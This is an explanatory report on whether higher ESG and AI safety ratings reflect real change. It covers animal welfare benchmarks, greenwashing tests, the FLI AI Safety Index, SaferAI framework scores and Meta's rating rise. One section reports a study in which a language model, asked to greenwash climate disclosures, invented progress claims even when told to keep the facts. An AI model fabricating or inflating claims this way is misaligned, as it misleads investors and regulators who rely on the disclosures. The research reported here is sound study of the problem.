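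Improvement also has to be affordable and feasible. A steelworks can't eliminate its carbon emissions within a year, however much publicity it gets. Chatterji and Toffel found that firms responded most where they could improve cheaply, and Downar and colleagues found smaller emissions cuts at companies with many plants, industries and countries to manage.

Six cases can't establish which of these conditions are essential, especially since the successful ones were all laws. But they help to explain why two companies with identical policies might behave differently. A code that says suppliers should avoid excessive hours gives outsiders little to check. If the company instead sets a limit of 60 hours a week, names its factories and has an outside inspector publish the hours every year, a campaigner can quickly find a breach.

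## Signs that a score gain is symbolic

Few companies name their suppliers' factories and publish the hours people work in them, so outsiders usually have to work out from the rater's tables, the company's documents and public records whether a higher score reflects a change in conduct. Several tests can help, though none is conclusive. They go wrong for different reasons, so a gain that fails several is probably symbolic.

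### Where the points came from

The simplest test needs only the rater's marks and weights before and after the rise. If x′ᵢ and w′ᵢ are the later values, the change in score is:

S′ − S = Σ wᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) + Σ x′ᵢ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of the company's new marks at the old weights, and an analyst can divide it into disclosure items and outcome items. The second sum is the effect of the rater's new weights. For the invented company whose score rose from 32.5 to 72.5, the split is:

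- Disclosure items: 0.50 × (80 − 20) + 0.25 × (80 − 40) = 40 points
- Outcome items: 0.25 × (50 − 50) = 0 points, and changed weights: 0 points

A score gain that comes entirely from disclosure items is a reason to check whether the company's conduct has also improved. The main false alarm occurs when a company has just adopted a policy and its conduct will improve later.

When the weights also change, there is more than one reasonable way to split the gain. Suppose the rater had also cut the weight on policies from 0.50 to 0.25 and raised the weight on outcomes from 0.25 to 0.50. The final score would be 65, a rise of 32.5. Under the formula, 40 points come from the new marks and −7.5 from the new weights. It would be just as reasonable to value the new marks at the new weights and the change in weights at the old marks, which gives 25 points for the marks and +7.5 for the weights. The sign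 of the weight effect changes because the company first scored higher on outcomes than on policies, and later scored higher on policies. A fair compromise is to average the two results, which gives 32.5 points for the marks and 0 for the weights.

The formula does not work when the rater rewrites the questions, because the old and new scores measure different things. The analyst has to either rescore the old documents under the new questions or compare only the scores on questions that stayed the same.

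### Rescoring on results

The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare (BBFAW), which grades 150 of the world's largest food companies, changed its weights and questions after its scores had risen steadily for a decade. In *The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare 2023 Report*, Amos, Williams and Axberg attribute the rise largely to companies formalising their management of animal welfare and publishing more targets. On the ten questions about the effects on animals, however, the average score in 2021 was 12%, and 48 companies scored zero.

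BBFAW paused the benchmark in 2022. It doubled the number of these "performance impact" questions to 20, raised their weight from 45% to 55%, and added a group of questions on reducing reliance on animal products. The average overall score was 17% in 2023, compared with 34% in 2021. (BBFAW's website gives 32% for 2021, which makes the fall slightly smaller.)

The published weights and averages show where the remaining 17% came from.

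| Group of questions | Weight | Average score in 2023 | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 15% | 38% | 5.7 |
| Governance and management | 14% | 39% | 5.5 |
| Targets | 7% | 23% | 1.6 |
| Performance impact | 55% | 7% | 3.9 |
| Reducing reliance on animal products | 9% | 9% | 0.8 |

Policy and governance made up 29% of the weight but supplied nearly two-thirds of the average company's points.

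The new weights explain only a little of the fall, though. If performance impact still counted for 45%, with the other groups sharing the rest in their current proportions, the 2023 average would be about 20%. Removing the new questions on animal products as well would raise it to about 23%. Harder questions therefore probably caused most of the drop. Some covered beef cattle and farmed fish for the first time, and companies did badly on both. Amos and colleagues say the fall matched what BBFAW's modelling had predicted for the new criteria, so it is not a sign that companies had begun to treat animals worse.

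An analyst could apply this test to one company by recalculating its old and new scores with most of the weight on outcomes and checking whether the gain remains. The main cause of false alarms is missing data. Axberg, Williams and van de Weerd explain in *The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare Methodology Report 2023* that BBFAW relies entirely on what companies publish, even for performance impact. A company that keeps its pigs well but publishes no figures on their welfare gets no marks for it. In 2023, 126 of the 150 companies received the lowest impact rating, and it's impossible to tell from the ratings how many had poor results and how many hadn't reported any.

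The *BBFAW 2025 report* (Maddocks, 2026) gives an average score of 18%, up only slightly from 16% in 2022, with no company in the top tier.

### When the points arrived

A company that reacts to the rater's criteria tends to gain points soon after those criteria change, and mainly on the items that changed. To test for this, an analyst needs the dates of the rater's changes and the company's marks on each item, and calculates:

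Timing gap = average rise on changed items − average rise on unchanged items

If a company gains 30 marks on the changed items within six months and 2 on the others, the gap is 28. The same rise is more suspicious on items a company can satisfy with a document, as Cornaggia and Cornaggia found when Sustainalytics changed its weights.

There is little sign that companies reacted in this way to BBFAW's new criteria, although they had a good opportunity. BBFAW ran a pilot in April and May 2023 to show companies how they would score, and carried out the real assessments between October and December. In six months, a company can write a policy on pigs but usually can't rebuild its barns. The average score rose only from 16% to 17%, but BBFAW tightened some questions after the pilot, which may have hidden some gains. For example, 23 companies lost points because the benchmark stopped giving credit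 on the animal-products questions to companies that had not acknowledged a need to rely less on such products.

The timing test wrongly flags a company that writes down something it already does. BBFAW began asking companies for a clear commitment not to produce or sell foie gras, even if they didn't currently sell any. A supermarket that had never sold it could earn the marks by making that commitment, without changing its conduct or misleading anyone.

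### Results from an independent source

The most direct test uses records the company does not control, such as inspectors' reports, court cases or an outside laboratory's measurements. As in the studies of disclosure laws, the analyst subtracts the average improvement at similar companies from the company's own improvement.

Suppose a company's injury rate falls by 10% after its score rises, while the rate at 20 similar companies falls by 9% on average. If individual companies' changes typically differ from the average by six percentage points, the one-point difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, and the score gain looks symbolic so far.

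The analyst should choose the outcome measure before looking at the results, because two reasonable measures can move in opposite directions. The Food Standards Agency's *Annual Animal Welfare Report 2025/26* (2026) shows that the number of welfare law breaches its inspectors detected in slaughterhouses in England and Wales rose by 6%, while the number of animals affected by those breaches fell slightly. Detected breaches can also rise because inspectors look harder, which would make an improving company look worse.

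Emissions figures can also mislead. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) point out in *Measuring climate credibility?* that a company can lower its emissions by selling a plant, although the plant may pollute just as much under its new owner. In their data on 2,707 listed companies, a company's total emissions were exactly the same as the year before in 3,929 cases. The data don't show why, but some of these were probably old figures or estimates that nobody had updated.

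### Disclosure minus performance

Researchers who want to screen hundreds of companies at once often use a shortcut. They put a company's disclosure score and its performance score on a common scale, by measuring how many standard deviations each is from the average, and subtract:

Gap = standardised disclosure score − standardised performance score

A company that is two standard deviations above average on disclosure and one below average on performance has a gap of 3, which is supposed to indicate a high risk of greenwashing.

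*What you see is not what you get* (Kathan, Utz and colleagues, 2025) checked this shortcut against actual accusations of greenwashing. It covers 848 companies from the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large and medium-sized European companies, between 2015 and 2023. Research assistants searched the web, campaign groups' sites and social media for accusations against each company in each year. They found 417 cases, each covering one company in one year, and four other researchers rated how serious each was. Not all of the accusations had been proved.

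The shortcut did poorly. Kathan and colleagues divided the companies' annual records into four equal groups by the size of the gap. A test no better than chance would put about 25% of the cases in the highest-risk quarter.

| Score that stood for performance | Cases in the highest-risk quarter | All cases with data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSEG's ESG score | 98 | 391 | 25% |
| Bloomberg's ESG score | 119 | 376 | 32% |

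The first version was no better than chance, and the second was only slightly better, probably because ESG scores also reward disclosure. The formula therefore subtracts one score that depends on disclosure from another.

Kathan and colleagues built separate measures of apparent and real environmental performance. Apparent performance covers what companies say about themselves, such as having an emissions target, an energy efficiency policy or a partnership with an environmental group. Real performance covers emissions relative to revenue and the number of incidents that the news aggregator RepRisk recorded on subjects such as damage to landscapes. They used a regression to find the weights that best matched the seriousness of the accusations. In the model, apparent performance adds to greenwashing risk only where it exceeds real performance.

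Apparent performance correlated positively with ESG scores from LSEG (+0.57) and Bloomberg (+0.38), and real performance correlated negatively with both (−0.26 and −0.18). Between 2015 and 2023, average apparent performance rose by roughly 40%, while real performance stayed about the same.

This result fits the other evidence that ESG scores follow what companies publish, but it is partly circular because Kathan and colleagues chose the weights to match accusations of greenwashing, and one of the incident categories, misleading communications, is close to such an accusation. The incident counts also aren't adjusted for company size, which tends to raise both incidents and ESG scores.

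Larger and better-known companies also attract more accusations. The quarter of records with the highest LSEG scores contained 246 cases, compared with 23 in the lowest quarter. But within that top quarter, the largest companies accounted for 138 cases and the smallest for seven. As with other counts of scandals, part of the difference probably reflects the extra scrutiny these companies receive.

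The new model separates accused from unaccused companies much better than the shortcut does. At its best cut-off, it flags 75% of the cases and correctly clears 82% of the other records. But only 417 of the 5,888 records are cases, so about 310 flags would be correct and 980 would be false alarms. Roughly three out of four flagged companies would have faced no accusation that year. These figures come from the data that Kathan and colleagues used to build the model, so it would probably do worse on new companies.

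Combining climate talk with emissions data doesn't solve the problem either. Chortareas and colleagues looked at companies that talked about climate in earnings calls more than their peers did while their own emissions rose. These companies were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have a greenwashing incident in RepRisk's records the next year, but the difference could easily be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

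### How the company words its promises

The clothing company's code might say that it "may consider reducing orders from factories with excessive hours", or that from 1 January 2027 it "will stop ordering from any factory where the average week exceeds 60 hours". Both could earn the same policy marks, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept its word only with the second.

An analyst can test the wording by collecting every commitment in the company's documents and calculating the share that use "will" or "must", set a threshold and give a date. If the company gains marks for policy while this share stays low, it has probably published little that binds it.

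Greggs, a British bakery chain, shows why the analyst should do this clause by clause. Its chief executive wrote in her foreword to the 2023 BBFAW report that all the company's chickens would have a maximum stocking density of 30 kg per square metre, on the original timetable of an industry-wide welfare commitment. On slower-growing breeds, she gave no number or timetable, writing only that the company would "continue to work" towards them.

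Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, automated a similar test. They trained a language model to find climate commitments in the annual reports of companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in developed countries, and to judge whether each paragraph was specific. The investment magazine IPE quotes their definition of a specific paragraph as one with "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". Their measure is:

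Cheap talk index = vague commitment paragraphs ÷ all commitment paragraphs

Bingler and colleagues' cheap talk index is the share of a report's commitment paragraphs that are vague, so a report with 15 vague paragraphs out of 20 scores 0.75. They applied it to 14,584 reports for 2010–2020. Companies that Climate Action 100+, a coalition of large investors, had singled out for pressure had less cheap talk in their reports. Voluntary climate disclosure was associated with more cheap talk.

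Bingler and colleagues also linked cheap talk to faster growth in emissions, but the evidence is limited. The regressions in their presentation slides compare wording and emissions growth in the same year, so they don't show that vague promises predict later emissions. The link was significant only in 2017–2020, not over 2010–2020 as a whole, and was clearest for total emissions, some of which were estimates.

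A company can show these signs even when its gain isn't symbolic, mainly when its lawyers insist on cautious language but its managers act anyway. Joining a voluntary initiative isn't always symbolic either. *Walking the Talk?* (2025), which draws on surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries, found that banks that had signed international climate initiatives had stronger green practices than those that hadn't. Firms that borrowed from them were also more likely to make green investments.

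### Language models as scorers and polishers

A company can now improve its wording almost for free. *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one copy of a language model scores climate disclosures and another copy rewrites them. The study used the answers that 1,416 European companies gave to CDP in 2022 about their emissions targets and progress.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, first scored the answers both by rating each one from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs to find out how often each answer would win. Both methods separated companies on CDP's "A List" of leaders from the rest fairly well. But CDP chooses the A List largely by judging companies' answers, so this doesn't show that the model could tell which companies were cutting emissions.

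The researchers then asked the model to greenwash the answers of 100 companies that were not on the list.

| Version of the answer | Average rating (1 to 5) | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48% |
| Rewritten, with instructions to keep the facts and the length | 3.20 | 51% |
| Rewritten, with instructions to keep the facts | 3.52 | 59% |
| Rewritten freely | 3.59 | 62% |

Even small gains like these mattered because most answers had similar ratings. Before the rewriting, the average gap between these companies' ratings and the A List's was 17% of the scale. It fell to 11% with the strictest instructions and to 2% with none. Pairwise comparison still separated the two groups better after the rewriting because they had been further apart beforehand.

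Weak answers gained the most. One company had written in poor English that it aimed to cut its use of refrigerant gas by 25%. In the free rewrite, the model invented a claim that the company had already achieved a 10% cut. Several rewrites contained invented claims even when the instructions forbade them.

Specific wording never took much effort to produce, and it now takes so little that passing a wording test is very weak evidence of better conduct. The model may have favored text in its own style, and a human reader or a newer model might be harder to fool.

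### What the promise leaves out

A firm promise can still apply to only a small part of the business. To test coverage, an analyst needs the policy's scope and an independent list of what the company does, and calculates:

Coverage = harm within the policy's scope ÷ all the harm the company could address

Where possible, a policy's coverage should be the share of harm it addresses, not the share of products. Suppose a retailer buys eggs from one million caged hens and bans cages only for the eggs it sells in boxes, which come from 300,000 of those hens. The other eggs go into cakes and mayonnaise. The cage-free policy then covers 30% of the hens.

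Gaps like this are common. Amos and colleagues found that 131 of the 150 food companies had a formal policy on animal welfare in 2023, but 73% of those policies covered only certain species, places or products. Although 82% of companies had some commitment on close confinement, only 3% had one that covered everything relevant. Companies were also selective about which animals they made commitments on. Of those with eggs in their supply chains, 73% had gone cage-free or set a target for doing so, while only 9% of those with pigs had an equivalent target for ending sow stalls.

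Low coverage is not a sign of a symbolic gain if the company is introducing the policy in stages. Starting with hens makes sense, for example, if cage-free eggs are easy to buy. Checking again two years later usually helps, because a serious company will have extended the policy beyond hens by then.

### What happened to the promise later

A company can earn points for a strict promise, then weaken the promise before having to act on it. To test for this, an analyst needs every dated version of the policy, which web archives often hold even if the company has deleted the old ones. For each change, the analyst records whether it made the promise stricter or looser, and how many months remained before the promise would first have forced the company to act.

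Suppose the clothing company's 60-hour limit takes effect in January 2027, and in October 2026, with a third of its factories over the limit, the company changes "will stop ordering" to "will review its orders". That is a much worse sign than the same edit would have been two years earlier, when nobody knew which factories would be over. Some AI developers have also weakened written commitments as they came closer to applying.

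Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a promise, such as a badly chosen threshold. Greggs had aimed to reach BBFAW's top tier by 2025 but dropped that target after the pilot of the new criteria moved it from the second tier to the third. The benchmark had become harder, though a comparison of the company's two statements alone would suggest that it was retreating from its promise. To distinguish a justified revision from a retreat, an analyst can check whether the company published its reasons and whether it tightened the rest of the policy at the same time.

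### Who can spend money or stop an order

A policy that nobody has the staff or authority to carry out is unlikely to change much. For this test, an analyst looks for the budget, the number of people working on the policy, and the decisions they can block. Two ratios are useful:

- Staffing = people who check compliance ÷ sites they have to check
- Use of authority = orders or projects stopped ÷ cases where the policy called for stopping them

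If the clothing company has two inspectors for 800 factories, each would have to visit 400 a year, or more than one a day, to inspect them all annually. If the inspectors found 40 factories over the limit last year and buyers kept ordering from all of them, the company is not enforcing its code.

On most indexes, a company can answer the questions about this with a description alone. In BBFAW's 2023 results, 54% of companies reported who was responsible for animal welfare day to day, and 53% described what they did when someone broke their policy. Yet 93% of companies were in the bottom two impact ratings. A named manager may have no power over purchasing, just as the new Korean compensation committees did not change executives' pay.

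A low number of stopped projects does not always mean that a score gain is symbolic. If buyers know that the inspector will refuse a bad factory, they may never propose one. The second ratio therefore counts only cases where the policy called for action. A lack of specialist staff can also be misleading, because the owner of a small company may deal with the problem herself.

### Which tests are hardest to fake

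The tests are listed from hardest to easiest to fake. No study has compared them all, so this ranking is a judgement based on what a company would have to do to pass each one without improving its conduct.

| Test | How a company could pass without improving |
|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | Deceive inspectors, or move the harm to a supplier or a new owner |
| Resources and authority | Pay for staff and let them stop some profitable orders |
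| Score split and rescoring on outcomes | Supply flattering figures that nobody checks |
| Revision history | Leave a strict promise in place and ignore it, or make it vague from the start |
| Coverage | Extend the policy to everything on paper |
| Disclosure minus performance | Raise the ESG score that stands for performance, for example by publishing more policies |
| Timing | Wait a few months before publishing the new documents |
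| Wording | Ask a lawyer or a language model to edit the text |

The second row needs a caveat, because a company that pays inspectors and lets them stop orders has already changed its conduct somewhat. The company may still fail to shorten anyone's working week, which would be means–ends decoupling.

Tests that are easy to fake are still useful when a company fails them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of companies with real gains and 90% of those with symbolic gains pass the wording test. If the chance that a gain is real was 50% beforehand, a pass raises it only to 51%, while a fail lowers it to 33%. Now suppose that 60% of companies with real gains and 20% of those with symbolic gains pass the outcome test within three years. Starting again from 50%, a pass raises the chance to 75%, and a fail lowers it to 33%. The outcome test is much better at confirming a real gain, but an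 analyst has to wait three years for the result and can check the wording immediately.

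## What AI safety scorecards grade

People who rate AI developers work mainly from documents the developers wrote themselves, above all their safety frameworks. An analyst can check a framework's wording and coverage the same way they would check a clothing company's code for suppliers.

### What a safety framework contains

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found twelve that had done so and six that had promised but not delivered. Companies give the documents different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but they mostly contain the same four things:

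- Risk categories. Most companies cover between two and four, such as help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the AI.
- Capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it became dangerous. Meta's framework, for example, covers the automated break-in, from start to finish, of a corporate network with up-to-date defences.
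- Safeguards, such as security against theft of the model, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring of users.
- Decision rules, which set out what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold, and who decides.

The core of a framework is a conditional promise:

If capability ≥ threshold, then safeguards ≥ required level; otherwise pause development or release.

Companies' safety frameworks rarely make precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies did badly at defining how much risk they would accept, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A hypothetical precise commitment would be that if a model can solve half of a set of expert virology problems, the company will not release it until its filters block 99% of dangerous requests.

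Meta applied such a rule to its flagship model, Muse Spark. It tested the model and could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would substantially help someone make or release a chemical or biological weapon. That met Meta's "high risk" threshold. Meta then judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which its framework permits release. Meta had set the thresholds and also decided whether the model met them.

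### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published this fourth edition in July 2026 and still listed it as the latest on its website in late August.

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded the domains they knew about.

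The scoring differs from the weighted sum that most indices use, because the institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. Each reviewer looks at all the evidence on, say, a company's governance, decides which parts matter most and gives a single letter grade. The institute converts letters to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0) and averages them twice:

Domain score = average of the reviewers' grades

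Overall score = average of the six domain scores

Experts can therefore give little credit for a document they consider empty, which a mechanical scoring rule can't do. But neither a company nor anyone checking where its points came from can tell how many points each indicator is worth. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

The table compares the results with those of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

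| Company | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Winter 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | −0.07 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | −0.55 |
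| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | – |

Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. None scored above a D+, and six of the nine failed. The top three companies each got their best grade for information sharing.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the grades as based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The main problem, which the institute acknowledges, is that it's hard to tell a company with poor safety from one that publishes little. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* and attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

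In the Summer 2026 evidence on tests for dangerous capabilities, the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are almost entirely "Not Mentioned". All three failed the risk assessment domain. If one of them had tested its model thoroughly and told nobody, its entries would look the same.

### Sorting the 37 indicators

The indicators can be sorted into three types by their published definitions. An indicator is a disclosure item if a company could earn full marks just by writing, signing or publishing documents. Of the remaining indicators, those that concern how models performed in tests or what harm they did are outcome items. The rest are observed practices, which are things the company has to do.

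| Domain | Disclosure items | Observed practices | Outcome items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 14 | 5 |

The 18 disclosure items are:

- how openly the company describes its methods for bringing out a model's full abilities in tests
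- all four indicators on safety frameworks, because reviewers judge the published text
- the company's published strategy on existential safety
- its legal structure, and the openness and quality of its whistleblowing policy
- every information-sharing indicator except the one on its efforts to influence AI laws

The 14 observed practices are:

- testing for dangerous capabilities, experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm, independent review of safety tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws
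- protecting safeguards from later retraining, watermarking, user privacy and military work
- internal monitoring of models, safety research and support for outside researchers
- how the company treats employees who raise concerns
- its efforts to influence AI laws

Of the five outcome items, four are sets of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models behave, and the fifth is the record of major safety incidents.

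Three of these classifications are debatable. A legal structure that puts safety before profit is written in documents, but it can bind a company in a way that a policy can't. The incident indicator covers the company's response as well as the harm. Safety research is counted here as a practice because a company has to do the research before it can publish it. Reclassifying these three would leave between 17 and 19 disclosure items and four or five outcome items.

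Disclosure items therefore make up about half of the index, and outcome items about 14%. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, disclosure items would determine 51% of the overall score and outcome items 9%. The real shares are unknown because reviewers choose their own weights. O'Connor and Labowitz found a similar imbalance in ratings of labour and human rights, where 8% of indicators measured effects on people.

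Because the index grades observed practices, it is harder to satisfy with paperwork than many ESG ratings. One indicator is whether the company has run a controlled trial of human uplift, in which some people attempt a dangerous task with an AI model's help and others without it. A policy document would earn no credit here, and none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model under review. But most of the evidence on practices comes from the companies' own reports, which the institute says it can't verify and has to assume are truthful.

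The outcome items have better sources. Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, supply some of the benchmark results, and news reports and lawsuits reveal many of the incidents. These items can lower a company's grade whatever it publishes. For example, xAI failed the current harms domain after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children. Still, one reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute suggests treating benchmark scores as a minimum standard.

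Companies get credit on two disclosure items for dealing with the institute, one for completing its survey and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. Credit for the survey is easier to defend because the answers give reviewers information they would otherwise lack.

### SaferAI's scores for the documents alone

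SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, takes a narrower approach. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

Each framework gets a mark from 0 to 100% on each criterion, such as whether it states the maximum risk the company will accept in each category. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial answer with few details, 50% for a moderately detailed one, and 100% only for an exemplary one. A firm commitment scores higher than a promise to "consider" something, so the scoring includes a version of the wording test.

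Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues caution that they chose an ambitious standard, and that AI companies have had far less time to develop these practices than airlines have. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the standard doesn't explain all of the shortfall.

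Independent oversight was especially weak. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These gaps matter because a framework needs someone with the authority to delay a profitable release.

By the rule used above, all 65 criteria are disclosure items, which was a deliberate choice by Stelling and colleagues. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used every public document, but companies differ greatly in how much they publish, and Stelling and colleagues worried that this would favour large companies, as happens with ESG scores. They also wanted to grade standing commitments, and a report on one model may describe something the company did once and then abandoned.

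Stelling and colleagues state two limits of this choice. They take each framework at face value, so a company with excellent private safeguards scores badly if its document is thin, and a company can score well by writing detailed promises that it ignores. Outsiders also can't detect this policy–practice decoupling without independent audits.

The scorecards also grade whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could earn high marks for defining a capability threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It could also promise an outside audit but choose an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems. Even perfect compliance with such commitments would achieve little, an example of means–ends decoupling.

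Scoring also requires judgement, since people can disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. At least two other researchers reviewed every score, and the team published its reasoning for all 780, so anyone can check a company's marks against the text. The third-place score, 24% for the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, deserves extra scrutiny because SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.

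In 2025, Wang and co-authors tried to measure conduct a little more directly in an earlier exercise. They graded companies on whether public evidence showed that they had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. That evidence again depended heavily on what the companies disclosed.

### Why raters disagree about Meta

SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while two broader scorecards put Meta well below. Stelling and colleagues report the figures from AI Lab Watch, a project by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that also looks at safety practices outside the frameworks.

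| Rater | Meta | Google DeepMind | What it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 21% | 20% | Commitments in published frameworks |
| AI Lab Watch | 5% | 20% | A wider range of safety practices |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | 1.32 | 2.01 | 37 indicators, including research, testing, governance and incidents |

Google DeepMind's two scores of 20% come from different scales, so the match is a coincidence. The order of the two companies and the size of the gap between them do need explaining.

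Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. Meta's framework sets out how particular threats could lead to disaster and has more detailed commitments on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But broader scorecards also count safety work such as research and reports on individual models, and a company can do less of this work even if its framework is more explicit.

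SaferAI's one-point difference is too small to mean much. If a criterion carried the average weight of 1/65, raising a company's mark on it from 25% to 75% would add about 0.8 points to the company's total, so two such changes would reverse the order. The ranking also depends on how SaferAI weights its groups of criteria, because Meta led by six points on analysing risks and trailed by seven on treating them.

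The Future of Life Institute gave the two companies' frameworks similar grades, a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta. These grades aren't fully independent of SaferAI's, because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Most of the gap between the companies' overall grades from the institute comes from other domains, such as information sharing, where Google DeepMind got a B- and Meta a D+.

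### Meta's rise from sixth to fourth

Meta was the only company whose score rose between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, and it climbed from sixth place to fourth. Even its old score of 1.10 would have put it fourth in the new edition, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9.

xAI may have fallen partly because it disclosed less. It answered the institute's survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and its information-sharing grade dropped from C to D.

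That leaves the 0.22-point rise in Meta's score. The table shows its grades in each domain and the evidence that the newer edition mentions.

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Evidence in the newer edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | A detailed report on Muse Spark, and more internal and external testing |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | A $375 million jury finding on children's safety, and incidents with sexual companion chatbots |
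| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | A fuller published framework |
| Existential safety | F | F | New signs of engagement with extreme risks |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | A reasonable whistleblowing policy, but also attempts to suppress dissent |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | A completed survey, and a change in attitude to risk under new leadership |

The pattern looks suspicious because Meta improved in the two domains that depend most on disclosure and got worse in the only one with outcome items. Meta also completed the index's survey after the Future of Life Institute told it, in the Winter 2025 edition, that doing so could improve its score.

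Meta's score for current harms may have fallen because the institute added two indicators to that domain, on major incidents and military use, and reviewers marked the company down for problems that the previous edition didn't cover. The drop therefore doesn't prove that Meta's products became more dangerous.

The letter grades in the tables appear to round scores down, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C and a C+ starts at 2.3. If so, Meta's scores in the two disclosure-heavy domains rose by between 0 and 0.7 for safety frameworks and between 0.3 and 1.0 for information sharing. Each domain makes up a sixth of the total, so together they added between 0.05 and 0.28 points to the overall score. New documents and survey answers in these domains could therefore account for less than a quarter of the net rise or for all of it.

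The other two gains are harder to classify. The risk assessment grade probably rose because of the Muse Spark report, which describes many tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. If Meta had run similar tests on earlier models without publishing them, only its disclosure improved, but if the tests were new, its conduct changed too. Similarly, Meta's survey answers may have described whistleblower protections it already had.

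Two of the eight reviewers also left the panel and one joined. If the new reviewer had graded Meta a full letter higher in every domain than the person they replaced, Meta's overall score would have risen by about 0.14 points with no change in the evidence. The panel probably did not become more lenient in general, though, because every other company's score fell.

The public data can't show how much of Meta's rise came from newly published documents. Reviewers grade whole domains, so even their confidential grades would not show how much credit they gave for the survey, the framework or the tests. To find out, the institute would have to ask the same reviewers to grade each indicator separately in both editions, and Meta would have to reveal which of its tests and protections were new.

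## Whether AI developers' conduct has followed their written commitments

Outsiders can sometimes see what an AI developer does when a written commitment takes effect or is about to. The company may keep the commitment, break it, or rewrite it before it applies. It may also keep the commitment without achieving the intended result, as when the working week was still 70 hours after the clothing company's audits.

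The public cases cannot show how often any of these happens. Most promises about dangerous models apply only when a model reaches a threshold, and many do not apply yet. Reporters also have more reason to cover a breach than to cover a company running the tests it promised.

### Kept promises, with some late edits

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to some of its models, as its safety framework required. Under that framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to treat a model as over a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included filters to block dangerous content and stronger protection against theft of the model.

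Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had often been unsure whether its models had passed the policy's thresholds for adding safeguards, and had added the safeguards as a precaution. It also said the policy had led it to build more accurate filters. This is Anthropic's own account, but users and outside testers can confirm that the filters exist.

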